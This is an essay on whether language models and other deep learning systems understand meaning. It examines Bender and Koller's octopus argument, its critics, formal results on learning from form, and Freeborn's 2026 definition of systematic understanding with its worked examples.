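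Researchers still disagree about whether relations alone can make a system's words be about anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that they can't, even for the word "and". "A and B" is true only when A and B are both true. An electrical switch whose output is high only when both inputs are high follows the same pattern, but its inputs and outputs are voltages, not truth values. A pattern this small has many interpretations. A web of relations among thousands of concepts would have far fewer, though perhaps still more than one.

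### Words that refer through other people

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start with a student called Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence he has read, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this. If Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, even though he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel. Ants whose tracks happened to spell out the same sentence would not have said anything about anyone.

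The difference is that Luke got "Peano" from people whose use of it goes back, through other people, to Peano himself. Philosophers call the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head externalism. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history, so the model's words may refer too, even though the model has only had contact with text.

Mandelkern and Linzen add a human version of the octopus. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and a text screen is Izzy's only contact with the world. One day Izzy writes, "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably say that Izzy has joined our speech community. But they may say so partly because Izzy is human and obviously wants to get out, and we can be less sure that a language model wants anything.

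Mandelkern and Linzen point out in a footnote that this reply and Bender and Koller's argument can both be right. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, while Bender and Koller ask whether the model can learn what words mean. Luke's word, for example, refers to Peano even though Luke understands almost nothing about him.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have the modest, implicit intention to use words as its community does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it can't, and that its outputs therefore have no meaning except what readers pretend is there. They observe that "bat" may refer to an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and that only the speaker's intention determines which. They argue that an LLM encodes the word as the same list of numbers in either case.

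That is true only when the word enters the network. Keller and Eisenmann explain that later layers combine the numbers for "bat" with information from the surrounding text, and may drop the animal-related features if "baseball" appears earlier. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that training rewards an LLM only for predicting tokens, so any implicit intention it has must be to predict tokens. But a training task doesn't limit what a network represents in order to perform it. Othello-GPT, for example, was trained only to predict legal moves, and it came to represent the board.

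### Traces of the world in text

Others reject the fourth premise. People's thoughts and surroundings affect what they write, so a learner may be able to infer them from the writing. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement.

Bender and Koller discuss one such trace, the unit tests in GitHub's Java code, which check whether a program gives the right output for a particular input. They grant that a learner could in principle get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. In that case, they say, the learner would have partial grounding (a connection to things outside language) in addition to form.

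This concession weakens their argument more than it seems to. Real code is full of unit tests, and prose is full of definitions, descriptions of photographs and reports of what somebody meant. If all of this counts as more than form, the fourth premise is safe, but no actual language model has learned from form alone. If it counts as form, the premise needs an argument that learners can't use it to learn meaning.

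Translation raises a similar problem. Some models learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without paired sentences. Bender and Koller admit that if such models became as accurate as those trained on paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding, which would let them keep their conclusion however accurately the models translated.

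### What a learner can get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the question about unit tests into mathematics. Their learner can ask whether any two expressions, e and e′, have the same value in a given context κ. The answer comes from an "assertion oracle" for the language L:

ℵ_L(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise

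Real text is never such a reliable source of answers, so a learner with only text can't find out anything that this learner can't find out from assertions. The learner with the oracle must build a representation of each expression after finitely many questions. A second program, which can't consult the oracle, must then tell from the representations whether two expressions have the same value in any context where both are valid.

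Their first theorem is that this is always possible if the language is "strongly transparent", meaning that an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. In arithmetic, for example, 2 + 6 is 8 wherever it appears. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one that the oracle identifies as equal to the expression. It then stores that string's position in the list. "2 + 2" and "4" lead to the same position, so the second program only has to compare two numbers.

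This proof depends on strong transparency. Ordinary programs lack it whenever a variable such as x has different values in different places, and English lacks it because of words such as "she".

The second theorem shows that without strong transparency the task can be impossible. Suppose each program contains a number n and checks whether n is less than a secret number m, which may be infinite. The learner wants to know whether this check always gives the same result as the word "True". If it asks about values of n up to a million and the oracle answers yes every time, m could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001, in which case the check fails for every n above a million. However many questions the learner asks, the check could still fail for some larger number.

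Merrill and colleagues take this to strengthen Bender and Koller's point about assertions in code. The limit is real but has little to do with text. A learner that could run the programs would also have tried only finitely many values of n, and would be no better off unless someone told it the secret number. The result also depends on requiring perfect answers in infinitely many contexts. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can halve the remaining range with each question, and after about 20 questions it will have found the secret number or established that it is above a million. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their standard allows no errors and that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder to learn than code.

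### Photographs, human feedback and actions

Bender and Koller's conclusion covers only systems trained solely to predict strings. That was a fair description of GPT-2, but the leading models of 2026 also learn from images, human feedback and often the results of their own actions. Bender and Koller already allowed in 2020 that a system could learn meaning from additional data, to the extent that the data represent people's intents. The third premise is therefore false of current models, and the argument doesn't apply to them.

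Images supply some of what the octopus lacked. A person can point a phone at an apple and ask an AI model to name it, and Nonzero argues that such a model connects the word to the thing. As an example of what can go wrong without images, Keller and Eisenmann describe a test of GPT-3.5 in which a character finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model failed to recognise that the character would know what was inside. A later study traced many such errors to the models' failure to infer that people can see through a transparent bag. Stating this in the prompt corrected many of the errors, so text could supply at least some of what was missing.

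Human feedback is closer to the definition, since a rater's judgement carries information about whether a reply did what the person wanted. But Schüle (2024) argues in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that such training mainly controls what a model outputs and leaves its core semantic abilities largely unchanged. Schüle's reason is that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. If so, feedback adds little grounding, and whatever grasp of meaning those earlier models had came from text, which is a problem for Bender and Koller's argument.

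Actions matter most for the Java example, where an agent can write a program, run it and read the result. The agent then has the inputs and outputs that Bender and Koller's learner lacked. Bender and Koller treat a Java program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs, so the agent has direct evidence of meaning.

None of this shows that current systems understand language. A photograph of a dog does little to connect "inflation" or "grief" to anything, and if an argument that understanding is impossible fails, it doesn't follow that any system understands. Direct evidence about agents is also scarce. Van Duijn and colleagues' survey of the research lists no studies of linguistic understanding in LLM agents interacting with their surroundings.

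### Bender and Bubeck

In March 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the lead author of a 2023 paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. They debated whether LLMs really understand or only mimic their training data. According to *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), a summary by the Computer History Museum, which hosted the event, Bender's answer was much the same as in 2020. She argued that human understanding draws on context and cues from the speaker, that LLMs learn only the form of words, and that a chatbot's output makes sense to us because we interpret it.

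Bubeck said that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder" and that one can judge it only by talking to a system and probing how deep it can go. He also suggested asking whether a chatbot has helped you understand more, which is a question about the user's understanding rather than the chatbot's.

Bender defined understanding in terms of what a listener recovers from an utterance, while Bubeck described a way to judge understanding without defining it. They agreed that benchmarks are not enough. But Bubeck's alternative, a long conversation with the model, is the kind of evidence Bender trusts least, because the person talking to the model supplies so much of the meaning. A model could therefore do brilliantly in such a conversation without giving either of them a reason to change position.

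### What the definition left open

Because Bender and Koller stated their terms, critics can say which premise they reject. But the word "retrieve" in their definition also needs explaining. Van Duijn and colleagues report that LLMs can often infer what a speaker implies. For instance, if someone's only praise for a colleague is that they are always on time, a model can work out that the speaker may not think highly of the colleague. If describing an intent correctly counts as retrieving it, the model has understood the remark by Bender and Koller's definition. But if retrieving it requires a connection to actual colleagues, a model trained only on text can't meet the definition, whatever its test results.

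Some of the remaining disagreement is factual. Bender and Koller cite a finding that babies learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds by interacting with a person, but not from television or radio. This is evidence about children, and a machine that reads trillions of words may not need the same help. Researchers could train one model on text alone and another on text, images and the results of actions, then compare their answers to written questions about unfamiliar devices like the coconut catapult. In a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts and colleagues wrote that scepticism about future models "may be premature", since they knew of no definitive reason why such models could never understand language.

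That experiment would show how much a system can learn from text, but not whether meaning consists in intentions, in relations among concepts or in a community's history of using words. Philosophers disagreed about this long before language models existed, and some would say the question has a true answer. Until they agree on one, an argument that starts from a particular theory of meaning will mostly persuade people who already hold that theory.

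## A 2026 definition of understanding for deep learning systems

Bender and Koller's definition of understanding applies only to language, so it doesn't cover a network that recognises pictures or predicts the position of a planet. Freeborn proposed a more general definition in an April 2026 preprint. It covers any system that makes predictions about a target, including a network, a person or a colony of bees. He deliberately leaves out consciousness and communicative intent so that people on both sides of the debate can use the definition to locate their disagreement.

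### The four conditions

Freeborn calls what he is defining "systematic understanding". A system S has systematic understanding of a property p of a target T to the extent that:

1. S contains a model M that adequately represents some aspect of T.
2. M systematically tracks p without memorising it.
3. "Bridge principles" connect the terms of M with those of T.
4. S can use M to derive p, at least approximately.

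The definition applies to one property at a time, so a system can understand the shape of a planet's orbit without understanding what keeps the planet in it. A model is adequate if it suits the purpose the system uses it for. For instance, EQUATION ignores air resistance but is adequate for a steel ball rolling off a table.

A model can track a property by having the same structure as the target, which Freeborn calls structural understanding. His example is a physics student who describes a sample of radioactive barium with the equation dN/dt = −λN, where N is the number of nuclei left, t is time and λ is a constant. In the equation, the number of decays per second is proportional to N. This is an idealisation because real nuclei decay at random, but the number of nuclei in the sample follows the same pattern as N. Freeborn contrasts structural understanding with reductive understanding,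 in which the system derives the property from a more fundamental theory.

The student also has to take N as a count of nuclei and t as time in the laboratory. These are bridge principles, and without them the equation would not be about barium. In a deep learning system, they are the routines that turn the world into numbers and numbers into predictions. A camera converts light into pixel values, for example, and a decoding rule picks the label with the highest score. What understands is therefore usually the whole working pipeline and not the network alone:

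situation → input → internal representation → output → prediction

Freeborn counts a routine as part of the system only if it is fixed before anyone uses the system, runs automatically, and contributes to the system's own predictions. Fixing routines in advance prevents anyone from choosing them afterwards to make the system's answers come out right. The probes that found a model of the board inside Othello-GPT don't qualify, because only the researchers used them. Their results are evidence that the network has such a model, but the network meets the fourth condition by using the model to choose moves.

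This account is mainly model-based, but it also requires an ability, since the system must use the model it contains to predict. It requires no particular origin and no experience. EQUATION would understand how far objects fall in a vacuum, even if a programmer had typed in the formula, but LOOK-UP would not.

### Two tests for memorising

In Freeborn's sense, a system memorises if its success depends on accidental details of the examples it happened to train on. One way to check for this is to ask whether the system has compressed its data. Suppose you want to send someone a dataset D. You could list every item, which takes L(D) bits. Or you could send a hypothesis H, such as a formula, together with the corrections the other person needs to recover the data from it. The hypothesis compresses the data if

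L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of the corrections. Suppose the data are 1,000 measured falls, the other person already has the times, and each distance takes 20 bits to write down. The full list takes 20,000 bits. If the formula takes 500 bits and its errors take 6 bits per fall to correct, the total is only 6,500. A table like LOOK-UP's saves nothing, because it is the list.

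The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld had already argued that understanding is a kind of compression. On his view, one person understands something better than another if they can produce more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. He compares himself with logic students who have memorised a proof of 20 or 30 steps. A student who forgets one step is lost, but Wilkenfeld can work out the proof again from the few basic facts and rules he remembers.

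Compression is not enough for understanding, because shortcuts also compress data. "Grass means cow" is a very short rule that fits many photographs. Freeborn therefore adds a test of stability. The tester chooses a family Π of changes that should make no difference to the property, and checks whether the system's prediction p̂ stays about the same:

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω)) for every situation ω in the intended domain and every change π in Π

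A network that relies on grass to recognize cows fails this test when someone moves the cow to a beach. The predictions have to be right as well as stable, since a program that answers "cow" to every picture is also stable.

Both tests allow for degrees. A system understands its target better the more it compresses the target's real regularities and the wider the range of changes it can cope with. Freeborn illustrates this with the history of astronomy, adding a step before Kepler's ellipse and another after Newton's law of gravity. In the first, Tycho Brahe could predict Mars's position a short time ahead, but only from his records of its past positions. In the second, Carl Friedrich Gauss derived the form of Newton's law from a field that spreads evenly through three-dimensional space.

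How to compare two systems is less clear when one has the more compact model and the other copes with more changes. A version of EQUATION with an extra term for air resistance would be longer but work for more objects. Which version compresses better depends on the data, because the extra term is wasted on falls in a vacuum but saves many corrections on falls through air. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) develops a formal logic for claims such as "the student understands why the Earth orbits the sun better than the child does". In this logic, understanding has numbered levels, each with a stricter standard than the one below. But the logic doesn't determine what makes one standard stricter than another, so someone has to choose and rank the standards first.

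Compression is also hard to measure in a network. The image classifiers that fitted random labels had as many parameters as the ones that learned real labels, so we can't tell which ones memorised by counting parameters. Freeborn proposes asking whether the "effective description length" of what a system has learned grows in proportion to the number of training examples, as a lookup table's does. Researchers can only estimate this length, but Beckmann and Queloz report that the estimates typically fall when a network groks.

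### Two networks and the orbit of Mars

Freeborn imagines an inventor presenting Emperor Rudolf II with a mechanical neural network that predicts the position of Mars. He then trains two versions of it on Brahe's observations. The data include 12 oppositions, when Mars and the sun are on opposite sides of the Earth, and 10 further observations of Mars's longitude. Both versions take a date and return two angles that give Mars's position in the sky.

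The baseline version fits the angles to the dates directly. In effect, it draws one curve through the recorded longitudes and another through the latitudes, and it contains nothing about the sun or an orbit. The Keplerian version calculates the angles in several steps:

1. It assumes that Mars moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Training adjusts the ellipse's size, orientation and eccentricity, and the time Mars takes to go round it.
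2. It finds where Mars is on the ellipse on the given date, using Kepler's rule that a line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Mars therefore moves faster when it is closer to the sun.
3. It subtracts the Earth's position to get the direction from the Earth to Mars, and converts this direction into the two angles.

After training, the Keplerian version had an eccentricity of about 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, compared with modern values of about 0.093 and 687 days. Eccentricity is the distance from the centre of an ellipse to a focus, divided by half the ellipse's length, so it is 0 for a circle. Mars's orbit is about 0.4 per cent narrower than it is long.

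Freeborn credits even the baseline with a minimal understanding. He thinks it captures the regular interval between oppositions and the loops Mars makes when it appears to move backwards. This seems generous, because a curve through the oppositions can hardly show the loops. Oppositions are about two years apart, and Mars moves backwards for only about ten weeks around each one. The data also contain only a few dozen angles, fewer than almost any neural network has parameters, so the baseline may not have compressed them at all. He gives no score for dates held back from training, which would be the obvious way to find out.

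The Keplerian version has a much better claim to understand the orbit, but its designer supplied the ellipse, the area rule and the position of the sun. Freeborn acknowledges that this weakens the result, but points out that Kepler did not search through every possible curve either. He considers it debatable how far the understanding belongs to a deep learning system rather than to an extended system with built-in structure.

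The definition has no origin requirement, so it doesn't matter who came up with the ellipse. The pipeline contains a model of the orbit and derives the angles from it, so it understands the orbit to some degree. Training only supplied the numbers for a shape the designer had chosen. If Mars had moved in a circle centred on the sun, the network could have returned an eccentricity of 0, so it did learn from Brahe's observations that the orbit is not such a circle. But if the orbit had been egg-shaped, as Kepler believed for a while, the network would have returned the best-fitting ellipse and been wrong. Two people who agree on this and still argue about whether "the network" understands the orbit are probably using "the network" to refer to different systems.

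### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often understand their targets, but usually in a piecemeal way. He compares them with an ideal of scientific understanding, which he doesn't claim most science meets. In the ideal case, a model is written in explicit symbols, rests on more fundamental principles, and covers many cases with a few rules, as Newton's laws cover both cannonballs and planets. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis lists five ways in which networks typically fall short:

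1. Symbolic misalignment: the network's internal variables don't match the natural variables of the target.
2. Non-reducibility: the network has a patchwork of mappings that each work locally, instead of a few principles that generate them all.
3. Local fracturing: a small and harmless change can move an input into a region where a different piece of the patchwork applies, and the network then behaves very differently.
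4. Proxy-dependent fragmentation: the network learns regularities that exist only in its training data.
5. Representational fragmentation: the network mixes separate factors together across many units, so they can't easily be separated and reused.

He relates the last of these to a hypothesis by Kumar and colleagues (2025). In his summary, training can split an ability into disconnected, redundant fragments, which then become entangled with fragments of other abilities. This can happen even in a network with excellent outputs, and it makes the abilities harder to adapt independently.

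The hypothesis would explain why the same system can seem to understand when people see it solve a hard problem, but not when they see it fail at an easy one.

*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) explains why a patchwork should be the usual outcome. A large network can fit the same data in many ways, so many patchworks are possible. Training tends to find them early because it improves the network in small steps and can fix one region at a time. Once the training error is low, the basic training objective doesn't push the network to reorganise.

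A network should therefore find a unified solution only if something favours simplicity and the target has a simple regularity that the network can represent. The network that learned to add on a clock met both conditions, because weight decay favoured simplicity and addition has such a regularity. Freeborn suggests more tentatively that giving each number its own token also helped.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Song and Ye's smaller networks learned to divide modulo a prime number without memorising first, so training doesn't always produce a patchwork before a general rule. The account of local fracturing also needs a correction. In the networks Freeborn describes, the pieces of the function join up, so the output changes slope between pieces but doesn't jump. A sudden change in behaviour must come from a steep slope, or from the decoding step when two labels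 have nearly equal scores.

Symbolic misalignment depends on which variables one considers natural. Freeborn gives Othello-GPT as a mild example because it represents discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. But he also says that "mine" and "yours" fit the task better, so the network's variables were misaligned only with the researchers' first guess.

Freeborn's four cases (a torus, Mars, clock addition and Othello) are meant to show that networks can understand things, so they can't show how common fractured understanding is. For that he relies on research into shortcuts and on the study that found many partial rules for arithmetic in language models from 2024 or earlier. A proper test would need a broad sample of current systems and a way to count the separate principles each one uses.

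Humans also have piecemeal understanding. A physicist catches a ball without solving Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the moon. Freeborn counts this as real understanding and thinks much human understanding is similar. If patchwork competence means that a network doesn't understand, then the physicist doesn't understand how to catch a ball either.

The hypothesis also bears on a dispute about whether people can give unifying explanations of neural networks. Prasetya argued in 2022 that they can't, because each trained network needs its own enormously complex derivation. Erasmus and Brunet replied that a less unifying explanation is still an explanation. Freeborn thinks both sides overlook that only some networks are unified inside. But this partly changes the subject, because explaining a network's output from a million parameters could be laborious even if those parameters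 implement one simple rule.

### Who decides which changes are irrelevant

Nobody appears to have published a reply to Freeborn's definition yet, but his own examples and footnotes show some of its difficulties. For example, the stability test requires someone to list the changes that shouldn't matter.

Once the tester has specified the property, whether a change affects it is a matter of fact, and usually a clear one. Turning a picture upside down doesn't change whether it shows a cat, but it can turn a 6 into a 9. It is harder to decide which of the harmless changes a system must cope with. Suppose a network recognises cats in any position and any light, but fails when someone imperceptibly alters a few pixels. If the tester's list of changes includes such alterations, the network counts as understanding cats less well than if the list omits them. Two testers could therefore expect exactly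 the same behaviour from the network and still disagree about how well it understands cats. They would be disagreeing about the word "understanding" or, if the network is going to control something important, about which failures matter.

Freeborn accepts that the choice is "necessarily interest-relative" and says in a footnote that the bridge principles must specify it. This is odd, because bridge principles are supposed to be routines that the system runs automatically. The people testing a cat recogniser decide which changes are harmless, and the recogniser doesn't run their list.

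### Where the system ends

Bridge principles could also make understanding too easy. Suppose a designer puts a complete orbit calculator into the decoding step and attaches a network that passes the date through unchanged. The calculator is fixed in advance, runs automatically and contributes to every prediction, so it satisfies the three restrictions. The pipeline would then count as understanding the orbit, although the network does nothing useful. Freeborn mentions a stronger requirement, that the routines and the learned part form "a single, reliable end-to-end competence", but he doesn't explain how to check this. One possible test is to replace the trained network with an untrained one and measure how much worse the predictions get. In the Mars example, they would get much worse, because the orbit would have the wrong size, shape and period. In the calculator pipeline, a single line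 of code that passed on the date would do just as well as the network.

The torus example shows that the boundary can be hard to draw even without a trick. A torus is a surface shaped like a ring doughnut. Freeborn trained a network with 4,481 parameters on 262,144 points in a cube of space around a torus. For each point (x, y, z), the network had to return the value of

F(x, y, z) = (R − √(x² + y²))² + z² − r²

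with R = 2 and r = 0.7. F is zero on the torus, negative inside the dough and positive everywhere else. The property of interest is the torus's genus, or number of holes, which is 1. The training data gave values of F at single points and never mentioned holes.

To find out what surface the network had learned, Freeborn used marching cubes, a standard algorithm that builds a mesh of triangles where a function is zero. The Euler characteristic of a mesh, χ, is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. For a closed mesh in one piece, the genus is (2 − χ)/2. The mesh had χ = 0, so its genus was 1. He concludes that the system has a structural understanding of the torus's genus.

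In one footnote, Freeborn describes marching cubes as the investigator's tool, not part of the system. In the next, he treats it as the system's way of deriving the genus, which agrees with the main text. Without marching cubes and the count that follows, the system only returns a number for each point, so it doesn't derive the genus and fails the fourth condition.

If the attached program counts as part of the system, the system meets that condition, but the program may account for much of the result. The training points form a regular grid, and marching cubes would find a surface with one hole in the training data alone, so a lookup table with the same program attached would also give the right genus. The network adds compression, since each parameter replaces nearly 60 values. That compression is modest, because the formula that produced the data contains only two adjustable numbers, R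 and r. It seems fair to say that the network has a compact model of the surface and that the attached program works out how many holes the surface has.

### Prediction without causes

The definition requires a system to predict a property but not to identify its causes. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, so the probability of a storm given a low reading, P(storm | low reading), is high. But pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is no higher than usual. Here "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone has set the reading by hand. Freeborn suggests that causal understanding would require a model to predict the effects of such interventions correctly, but he leaves this for later work.

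The stability test already captures some of this. Tampering with a barometer doesn't change the weather, so a system that relies on the needle would fail if the tester included tampering among the harmless changes. But the test covers only changes that leave the property as it was, so it can't show whether a system can predict the effect of a relevant change. The Keplerian network, for example, has no variable for the mass of the sun, so it can't predict how the orbit would change if the sun were heavier.

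This doesn't matter for predicting where Mars will be next month, but it matters a great deal to Queloz and Beckmann's doctor, who has to know whether a treatment would change the course of the disease, not only which patients tend to recover. A model could meet all four of Freeborn's conditions for the property "will this patient recover?" and still be a poor guide to treatment. Freeborn doesn't claim otherwise, since he describes his account as deliberately thin and only one useful starting point.

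### Systems on which the proposals disagree

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three tiers of it in LLMs. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways the same thing can appear, as when one internal pattern responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can include tracking changes in the world. Principled understanding connects many facts through a compact procedure that generates them, as in the network that adds on a clock.

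Like Freeborn, they find that a model's competence usually comes from a patchwork of mechanisms, which they call a "motley mix". For example, Claude 3.5, an older model, adds numbers by combining partial rules like those that Nikankin and colleagues found. Bad mechanisms can also outweigh good ones. Researchers found that some language models have a mechanism that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to its content can outweigh it, making the models less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd.

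Tamir and Shech, whom Freeborn also discusses, propose indicators of understanding rather than a definition. A system shows more signs of understanding if it succeeds on new cases and related new tasks, represents only the information relevant to the task, and organises that information well. For example, a driver who has memorised directions between every pair of places in a city can get everywhere, and so can one who has learned a map. But the driver with the map has less to remember and can find another way when a road is closed.

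The same system can count as understanding under one of these proposals but not under another. Suppose an LLM has learned the opening years of a thousand bridges. No rule generates the years, so the model has to store each one. For Beckmann and Queloz, this can be state-of-the-world understanding, provided that the model links its concept of each bridge to the year and doesn't just repeat a likely string of words. Under Freeborn's definition, it looks like memorising, because the model needs another entry for each new bridge.

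His two tests can give different results here. The model passes the stability test if it gives the same year however people phrase the question. It fails the compression test if the data are a list of bridges and years, but if the data are all the sentences that mention those years, storing each year once compresses them a lot. The verdict therefore depends on whether the target is the bridges or what people write about them. Once the target is specified, the remaining disagreement seems to be about the word "understanding". Everyone can agree that the model has the years right and can't work out the year of a bridge it has never read about. Many people would say that it knows these facts but would find it strange to say that it understands them.

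The Keplerian network is another such case. Beckmann and Queloz attribute principled understanding to a model that "discovers and implements" a procedure, but this network implements the ellipse without discovering it. It still has some understanding of the orbit on Freeborn's definition. It does well on Tamir and Shech's indicators because it keeps the eccentricity and the period as separate quantities, though its designer arranged them that way. It could also help with a related task, such as working out when Mars is closest to the sun, which the baseline network could not do.

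If discovery matters, we need to know whether a network can find the ellipse without having it built in. Freeborn leaves this open, but Liu and colleagues provide some relevant evidence. Their transformer came to represent the dimensions of elliptical orbits without being given an ellipse. However, it learned from simulated positions in space, which is easier than working from angles in the sky as seen from a moving Earth, as Kepler had to.
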